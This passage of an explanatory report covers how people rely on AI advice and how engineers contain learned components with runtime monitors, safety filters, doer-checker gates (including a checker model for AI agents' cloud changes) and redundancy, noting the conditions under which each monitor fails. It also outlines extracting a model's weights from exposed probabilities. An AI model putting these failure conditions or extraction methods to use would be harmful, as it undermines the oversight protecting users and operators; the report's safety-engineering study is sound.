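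The contract need not require high accuracy. A yes-or-no classifier might be right in 90 per cent of daytime cases and 10 per cent of night-time cases, with equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy would be 50 per cent, no better than chance. But someone who knew the pattern could accept its answers by day, reverse them by night and be right 90 per cent of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that one can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

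Trust in a model is called warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. If people trust a good model because its screen looks polished, their trust is unwarranted even if nothing goes wrong, because they would trust a bad model with the same screen just as much. Researchers can test for this by measuring trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If drivers in a simulator rate their trust at 6 out of 7, and still at 5.9 after engineers double the camera error, very little of their trust was warranted. The test is fair only if the drivers have had a chance to notice the change, and noticing it takes a long time when errors are rare.

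### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they predict behaviour poorly. In the experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), how much people said they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in their behaviour.

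How often people accept advice is a direct measure of reliance, but *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that there is no agreed correct acceptance rate. The table shows why no single rate could work. In it, three people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 80 times, and each accepts the advice 80 times.

| Person | Accepts right advice | Rejects right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice | Correct decisions |
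|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises every mistake | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Rejects advice at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Rejects only right advice | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |

Accepting every recommendation would have given 80 correct decisions, more than either the second or third person achieved. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the loss caused by following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell when to follow it. If the available information is sufficient to achieve the first person's perfect record, the ideal acceptance rate is 80 per cent, and the other two do worse only because they reject the wrong cases.

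A stricter measure accounts for what people would have decided alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, about half of which used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Participants decide alone, see the AI's advice and decide again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switched to the advice when they were initially wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they kept their original answer when it was right and the advice was wrong.

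Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, the advice is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases, only the person in 14, only the advice in 24, and neither in 6. If the person never changes an answer that the advice confirms, the number of correct final decisions is

56 + 24 · RAIR + 14 · RSR

With a RAIR of 75 per cent and an RSR of 50 per cent, this comes to 81, one more than the AI's advice achieves alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, so this person's reliance narrowly meets their definition.

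*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements after which the person adopts the advice. Here it is 25 out of 38. Someone who switched to right advice 11 times and to wrong advice 14 times would have the same switch fraction but make only 67 correct decisions, fewer than without any advice.

In 20 of the 22 studies, participants went through several steps of this kind. Deciding before seeing the advice probably makes people more independent than they would be at work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start. Buçinca and colleagues tested it in 2021 as a way to reduce overreliance. Measured RSR may therefore be higher than it would be at work.

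### When people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest comparison of people, AI and the two together, combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences by Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39).

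The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

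Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two working alone is a demanding test. Chance variation slightly inflates the score to beat, because researchers pick the higher of two measured scores after the fact. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor predictor for any particular application. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

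Most of those systems predate today's language models. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. Only 171 of the results include the AI working alone. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap with the earlier ones, so there is no clear sign of improvement or decline. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

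Results from medicine seem more favourable. Most of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits for teams of people and AI. But researchers usually measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes, and a benefit over doctors alone is compatible with both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses.

### Explanations, stated confidence and feedback

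In the 2024 analysis, adding explanations or confidence levels to an AI's advice did not significantly change how a person and an AI working together performed relative to the better of the two alone. Many designers hope that these additions will help people catch more mistakes.

Studies that separate RAIR from RSR suggest why. Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept right advice more often than feature-based explanations did, but to reject wrong advice less often than having no explanation did. Such effects nearly cancel out. In the calculation above, raising RAIR from 75 to 90 per cent while RSR falls from 50 to 30 per cent increases the number of correct decisions only from 81 to 81.8.

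Language models write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from a language model increased reliance on both. Inconsistencies within an explanation and links to sources each reduced reliance on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues reported the same year that people overestimated how accurate language models were, and that longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy. Wording that reflected the model's computed confidence made people's estimates more accurate, so stated confidence can help if it is well calibrated.

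Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the technical specifications separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people who saw them followed the advice more, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was no more accurate in those cases. When the conclusions disagreed, seeing them did not change how much people followed the advice. Agreement probably is a good sign in most systems, so it was reasonable to trust it, but participants missed the warning that disagreement would normally give. Written explanations did not help them find mistakes either. The explanations made people follow the advice more whether or not it was right, which still improved decisions on average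 because most of the advice was right.

Higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose tended to accept wrong advice more often. Participants who took longer to decide were better at rejecting wrong advice but worse at accepting correct advice.

People may lack the chance to learn when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied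 feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

If feedback matters most, it will be hard to provide in some applications. A loan officer, for example, has to wait as long as the bank's monitoring team for the correct answers, or labels. Raees and Papangelis found better results for second opinions and for methods that make people think before accepting advice. However, 20 of their 22 studies recruited people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI.

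### Why rare errors are hard to supervise

Suppose the driver of the lane-keeping vehicle has to intervene on one trip in 10,000. A driver who makes 500 trips a year would do so about once in 20 years. By the rule of three, a year without a problem rules out only failure rates above one trip in 167. From that year, the driver cannot distinguish this vehicle from one that fails 50 times as often, and so has little basis for judging how much to trust it.

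People are also worse at noticing things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching images for a tool missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. A driver may have less than a second to notice a problem, but people also miss problems when they have much longer. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and then ran aground.

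Even an attentive supervisor can do more harm than good. Suppose a supervisor catches 90 per cent of a classifier's wrong answers but also overrules 2 per cent of its right ones. The table gives the results for 100,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Wrong answers from the classifier | Caught | Missed | Right answers overruled | Errors with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
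| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 2,080 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 2,008 |

The same supervisor removes most of the errors in the first row and multiplies them by 20 in the last. If h is the share of wrong answers caught and f the share of right answers overruled, supervision reduces the number of errors only if the classifier's error rate exceeds

f / (h + f)

which is about 2.2 per cent here. This may be part of the reason why combinations do worse when the AI is better alone.

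Some errors do more harm than others, though. In the last row, supervision prevents 90 wrong answers but causes 1,998 needless interventions. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 22 times as much harm as a needless intervention, which might be true if the intervention is a gentle stop and the wrong answer would cause a crash.

One way to keep supervisors alert is to show them errors more often. Airport security services insert fake weapons into scanner images, which gives screeners practice and shows their employers how many threats they miss. A carmaker could plant camera errors in a simulator, but doing so on a public road would be reckless.

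### What practitioners mean by a trustworthy system

In March and April 2026, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as telecommunications, defence, banking and car-making for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). The practitioners described a trustworthy system in similar terms, as one that consistently does what it is supposed to do and nothing else. An architect of defence surveillance systems added that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output (model stability), and that the system should not secretly contact an outside server.

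These are properties of the system, with little mention of how users feel about it. One interviewee, who modernises companies' software, said he did not trust AI at all and relied on human checks and quality gates around it for trustworthiness. Some security designs also treat the model as untrusted and limit what the rest of the system lets it do.

The interviewees agreed less on how to establish trustworthiness. Bosch and colleagues distinguish measuring outcomes in use, following a disciplined engineering process, accepting results within a statistical margin, and containing the model. Measuring outcomes works for a development lead at a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, because feedback arrives within seconds when an airline uses the software to recover from a disruption. It would not suit an architect of driver-assistance systems whose target was one failure in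 100 million hours. He said his field does not yet have the methods to show that a system meets that target. The study is based on 18 interviews, with some interviewees recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it shows that these approaches exist but not how common they are.

The same development lead described what the study calls the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most generated results are right but nobody knows which ones. Suppose a programmer takes 20 minutes to write a piece of code, and an AI's version is right 80 per cent of the time. For ten pieces, the programmer has to check all ten and rewrite two. If each check takes 10 minutes, the total is 140 minutes, compared with 200 for writing all ten without the AI. If each check takes 18 minutes, the total is 220. The AI saves time only if checking takes less than 80 per cent as long as writing, so a tool that makes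 checking quicker can be worth as much as a more accurate model.

People can also keep trusting a system for its past performance after the system has changed. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled that engineers had given one vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle left its course after the third obstacle, and its emergency cut-off had to stop it.

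## Combining learned and conventional parts into a dependable system

The underwater vehicle's emergency cut-off worked even though its steering software had gone wrong. A system can therefore remain safe despite an unsafe learned component if another part covers the failure. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that trustworthiness depends on the requirements of the setting, such as timing and resilience, so it cannot be a property of the AI model alone. McDaniel and colleagues suggest working backwards from the system to find which properties the model needs. For example, the lane-keeping vehicle needs a camera error below 35 cm, but only on images it will encounter.

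Some properties are easier than others to add from outside the learned component. A backup can keep the vehicle in its lane, but it doesn't help engineers find out why the camera model misread the road. The arrangements below mainly provide stability and controllability, and each depends on a condition that engineers have to check.

| Arrangement | If the learned part proposes something dangerous | Condition for the guarantee |
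|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified controller takes over | The monitor knows the state and switches while the backup can still recover |
| Safety filter | A program changes the command as little as possible | A permitted command exists at every step |
| Doer-checker | A checker blocks the action | The checker recognises the danger, and blocking is safe |
| Redundancy | Another component with the same task contradicts it | The components rarely fail on the same cases |

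### Simplex

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update controllers in running systems. *GURU* (2026) mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it as a complement to testing and verification when the whole learned system cannot be verified.

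In the lane-keeping vehicle, let one unit again be 20 cm and the steering limit 1 unit per step, and suppose that the vehicle must stay within 3 units (60 cm) of the centre. The backup steers fully inwards. At each step:

1. The learned controller proposes a steering command u.
2. The monitor predicts the next deviation, 1.2x + u.
3. If the prediction is within 3 units, the vehicle carries out the command.
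4. Otherwise, the backup steers.

Even from the edge of the range, the backup controller reduces the vehicle's deviation to 1.2 · 3 − 1 = 2.6 units. The next deviation is within 3 units whichever controller acts, so the vehicle stays within the range whatever the learned controller proposes.

The argument holds only if the monitor has the correct value of x. If the monitor takes x from the camera model and the model wrongly returns zero, the monitor treats the vehicle as centred in its lane and never switches. It needs a separate measurement of x, for example from magnets in the road. The equation must also be right. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) explains that the monitor predicts with a nominal model of the system, and that the real system may behave differently.

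Finally, the backup has to act at once. If the learned controller stays in charge for a few more steps after the monitor decides to switch, and steers fully outwards, the monitor has to keep the vehicle closer to the centre so that it is still within 60 cm when the backup takes over.

| Delay before the backup acts | Largest predicted deviation the monitor can allow |
|---|---|
| None | 60 cm |
| 1 step | 33 cm |
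| 2 steps | 11 cm |
| 3 steps | No value is small enough |

Three steps take 0.15 seconds. With that delay, a failed controller can push the vehicle from the exact centre to 73 cm.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of late switching on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. The robot had two backup controllers, a slow one and a faster one, and the team computed in advance the states from which each could recover safely. To simulate a fault, they reversed the main controller's turning commands.

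In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, the monitor looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The simulated robot stayed within 0.98 m in all 4,000 runs. The same look-ahead failed badly on the real robot.

| Look-ahead | Largest deviation, slow backup (m) | Largest deviation, fast backup (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 11.44 | 9.46 |
| 5 steps | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps | 0.94 | 0.94 |
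| 15 steps | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Jäger and colleagues attribute the difference to physical effects that their equations left out, such as wheel slip. They chose the longer look-ahead by trial, so the guarantee on the real robot is statistical. With 10 steps and a single backup, the robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3.5 per cent.

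The choice of backup also affects the range of states in which the learned controller can operate. In the simulation, the fast backup recovered in 2.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.8, but it could recover from fewer states, so the monitor had to switch to it earlier. If a backup's safe region were very small, the monitor would keep interrupting the learned controller even when it was working correctly.

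In the last test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver controlled the robot on an urban track. In three runs with a 12-step look-ahead, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The monitor's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available at each step. Three runs are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a monitor can supervise a real robot without intervening constantly.

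### Safety filters

Simplex replaces the learned controller's command completely, whereas a safety filter corrects it. The usual filter relies on a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe range and zero at its edge. For the vehicle, h can be the distance left to the limit, 3 − |x|. The filter requires that each step use up only part of that distance, for instance

h(x(t+1)) ≥ 0.5 h(x(t))

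and executes the permitted command closest to the one proposed. At a deviation of 2 units, the remaining distance is 1, so the next deviation may be at most 2.5. The drift alone takes the vehicle to 2.4. If the learned controller proposes steering outwards by 0.5, the filter reduces this to 0.1. The Simplex monitor would have let the full 0.5 through, because 2.9 is still within the limit. The filter steps in earlier, but more gently.

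The guarantee fails if no permitted command exists. Suppose an engineer sets the limit at 6 units, forgetting that the steering cannot hold the vehicle beyond 5. At 5.5 units, the filter requires the next deviation to be at most 5.75, which takes 0.85 units of inward steering and is still possible. At 5.75, the next deviation may be at most 5.875, which takes 1.025 units. The steering cannot provide that much, so no command satisfies the filter.

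Jäger and colleagues describe this problem in their review of earlier work. They add that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs is still an open problem, and that for some systems it is hard to guarantee that the optimisation finishes in time. Near the edge of the safe range, small fluctuations can also switch the correction on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother steering, but if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command leads straight into it.

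### Doer and checker

Vanderbilt University's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Workshop* (2020), the detailed report on the NITRD workshop mentioned earlier, calls for research on the doer-checker pattern, in which one party performs each transaction and another must check it before it goes through. Suppose a software agent prepares payments, and a short conventional program releases them only if the recipient is on an approved list and the amount is below a limit. We can then know that the agent cannot pay an unapproved recipient without understanding how the agent works. But it can still pay an approved supplier twice, because the program does not check for duplicates. The pattern also requires that blocking an action be safe, as it usually is for a payment but not for steering a vehicle.

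Perception Simplex applies the pattern to a car's obstacle detection. The doer is a learned driving system. The checker is a conventional program that groups the points measured by a lidar, a laser distance sensor, and brakes if the learned system has missed something. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain that this program is certain to find an obstacle at distance d if its height is at least

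k·d + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. This sets a maximum safe speed. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m, for example, the checker is certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. For an obstacle 0.3 m high, the distance is 20 m and the speed about 43 km/h.

The proof assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that obstacles are standing still or moving away, so the guarantee does not cover a child running into the road.

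Bansal and colleagues tested the arrangement in a driving simulator. They made the learned system miss an obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road. In ten runs with an obstacle in the lane, the car hit it every time without the checker and never with it. Ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 26 per cent, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof. The runs are better evidence of the checker's drawbacks. When the obstacle was beside the lane, the learned system finished all ten routes by itself, but the checker braked so often that the car finished only one.

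To reduce this, they let the checker use the learned system's lane estimate, so that it could respond to obstacles in the next lane by just releasing the throttle. The car then finished seven routes. They prove that the checker may not use any output that the learned obstacle detector also depends on, because a single fault could then make both miss an obstacle. They allow the lane estimate because neither it nor the obstacle detection is computed from the other.

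That argument is weaker than it sounds. Both outputs come from one network and the same sensor data, so low sun could make both wrong at once. The guarantee covers only faults in obstacle detection, and Bansal and colleagues show that the new link raises the risk when lane detection fails too. Suppose a lane fault by itself causes a system failure with probability 0.1, an unchecked obstacle fault causes one with probability 0.5, and a lane fault stops the checker from catching the obstacle fault with probability 0.5. If both faults occur, the system fails in 55 per cent of cases without a checker, 10 per cent with a separate checker and 32.5 per cent with one that uses the lane estimate. A separate checker seems the better choice for the lane-keeping vehicle, because its lane estimate is the doubtful part.

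When the doer is a language model, the checker is often another one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate of this kind for changes that AI agents try to make to cloud computing systems. The gate can guarantee that no change bypasses it, but not that it judges every change correctly. The probability of a correct judgment depends on how often the checker makes the same mistake as the doer.

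### Redundancy and shared errors

Suppose two detectors each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, and the vehicle brakes if either raises an alarm. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.01 · 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01 per cent of pedestrians. But if the second detector misses 30 per cent of the pedestrians that the first one misses, the result is

0.01 · 0.30 = 0.003

or 0.3 per cent. Among a million pedestrians, the detectors together miss 3,000 instead of 100. The second detector still removes 70 per cent of the misses, but anyone who assumed independence would underestimate the danger by a factor of 30.

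Adding more detectors of the same type barely helps, because a vote cannot correct errors they all make. Suppose each one fails on the same 0.3 per cent of cases as the others and independently on another 0.7 per cent. A majority vote of three is then wrong in about 0.315 per cent of cases, and a vote of five in 0.300 per cent.

Engineers can measure how much two detectors' misses overlap by running the second detector on pedestrians the first one missed. If each detector misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and their misses are independent, the second should miss about 1 per cent of this group. To support the claim that it misses at most 1 per cent, it has to catch about 300 of them in a row. Collecting those 300 takes about 30,000 labelled pedestrians, because the first detector misses only 1 in 100.

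Software engineers met this problem long before machine learning. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such programs on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread ambiguous specifications in the same way. Learned components may also fail together if they share training images and labels.

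Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers several hundred models, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. For one pair from different companies, with no publicly known connection, the rate was 99.87 per cent. With four possible answers, two models guessing at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may be worse at checking each other.

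Shared errors limit what voting can achieve. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time, so that answer often won the vote.

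The results for programming are somewhat better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that voting among three programs by the same model achieved 27 per cent of the benefit it would bring if their failures were independent. With three programs by different models, it achieved 44 per cent. Changing the programming language or the prompt helped less. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, so a team should first test whether it could use that model alone.

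Models from different companies are not necessarily independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that they train on overlapping public data and sometimes derive from the same base model. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how votes concentrate on the same wrong answer instead of counting how many different models vote.

Components that work in different ways are less likely to fail together than identical copies. According to *GURU*, the main concern about common-cause failures in nuclear plants' digital control systems is a software fault in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. A proposal from Vanderbilt University combines models based on lidar, radar and cameras with map data. Cameras and lidar are still not fully independent, since heavy snow affects both.

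### What one property costs another

*Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems* (Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab, 2025), the broadest recent review of design choices for systems with machine learning, includes none of these arrangements. It identifies 16 tactics from 206 publications, such as encrypting data, splitting a system into components and involving human experts, and records how each affects ten qualities. Of the 160 combinations of tactic and quality, 53 have a mainly positive effect, 22 a mainly negative one and 10 a mixed one. The evidence was insufficient for the other 75.

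The tactics most often worsen accuracy and the use of computing resources, with six negative effects on each. Replacing a network with explicit rules makes its decisions easier to explain but usually less accurate. A learned intrusion detector improves security and reliability but uses more computing power and makes the system harder to explain. Indykov and colleagues give the direction of each effect but not its size, so their table can help an engineer choose what to measure but not decide whether a tactic is worthwhile. The share of positive effects may be large partly because researchers often write about tactics they favour.

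Three conflicts bear directly on the properties in this report.

Detailed outputs make a model more observable, which helps engineers find faults, but they also help an attacker copy it. Suppose a bank's loan model computes the log-odds of repayment as a weighted sum of 20 inputs plus a constant. To copy it, an attacker must find 21 numbers, the 20 weights and the constant. Each exact probability the model returns gives the attacker one equation, so 21 well-chosen applications are enough to calculate them all. If the model answers only yes or no, each answer contains at most one bit of information, so learning the 21 numbers to a precision of 10 bits each takes at least 210 applications, and in practice many more.

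Large models are vulnerable too. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used the token probabilities revealed by OpenAI's interface to recover the complete final layer of two of its small language models for less than $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Designers usually settle this conflict by giving different people different outputs. The bank's engineers can log exact probabilities behind access controls, while applicants receive a decision and its main reasons. Vanderbilt University also lists query limits and added noise as possible defences, and calls for research on how these affect accuracy and explanations.

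**Limiting churn.** Retraining the sign reader left 187 errors in 10,000 test images, including 50 on images the old model had read correctly. Engineers could instead keep the old model and use the new one only for electronic signs. If the new model misreads two of the 60 electronic signs, where the old one misread 15, the total is again 187 errors, but only the answers for those 60 images can change.

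This approach requires the team to maintain a second model and a program that recognises electronic signs, and the program will sometimes be wrong. It makes sense for an urgent repair between scheduled releases, but if such repairs accumulate, the resulting collection of special cases is harder to debug than one model. Simplex eases the conflict differently. Its proof covers the backup and the monitor, so engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof, although they still have to check that the retrained controller doesn't trigger the backup more often.

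**Intervention against stability.** Two controllers that are each stable can make a loop unstable if the monitor keeps switching between them. Suppose the state consists of a position error p and a heading error q. At each step, controller 1 changes (p, q) to (2q, 0), and controller 2 changes it to (0, 2p). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. Alternating between them from (0, 1) gives

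(0, 1) → (2, 0) → (0, 4) → (8, 0) → (0, 16)

and the error doubles every time. One remedy is a minimum dwell time. If each controller stays in charge for at least two steps, the error disappears. Another is hysteresis, which means that the monitor returns control only once the system is well inside the safe region, so that small fluctuations at the boundary do not trigger another switch.

Jäger and colleagues met this conflict in practice. Their robot started its recovery with the slow backup and switched to the fast one when this would shorten the recovery. In simulation, this combination gave the learned controller more freedom than either backup alone. On the real robot with a 10-step look-ahead, the combination exceeded the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 cm, while the single backups had not exceeded it in 86 interventions. If the combination made no difference, the chance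 that all three violations would occur with it would be about 1 in 28. The violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the fast backup during a recovery. With a 15-step look-ahead, the combination kept the robot within 0.58 m, but the monitor took control from the main controller earlier.
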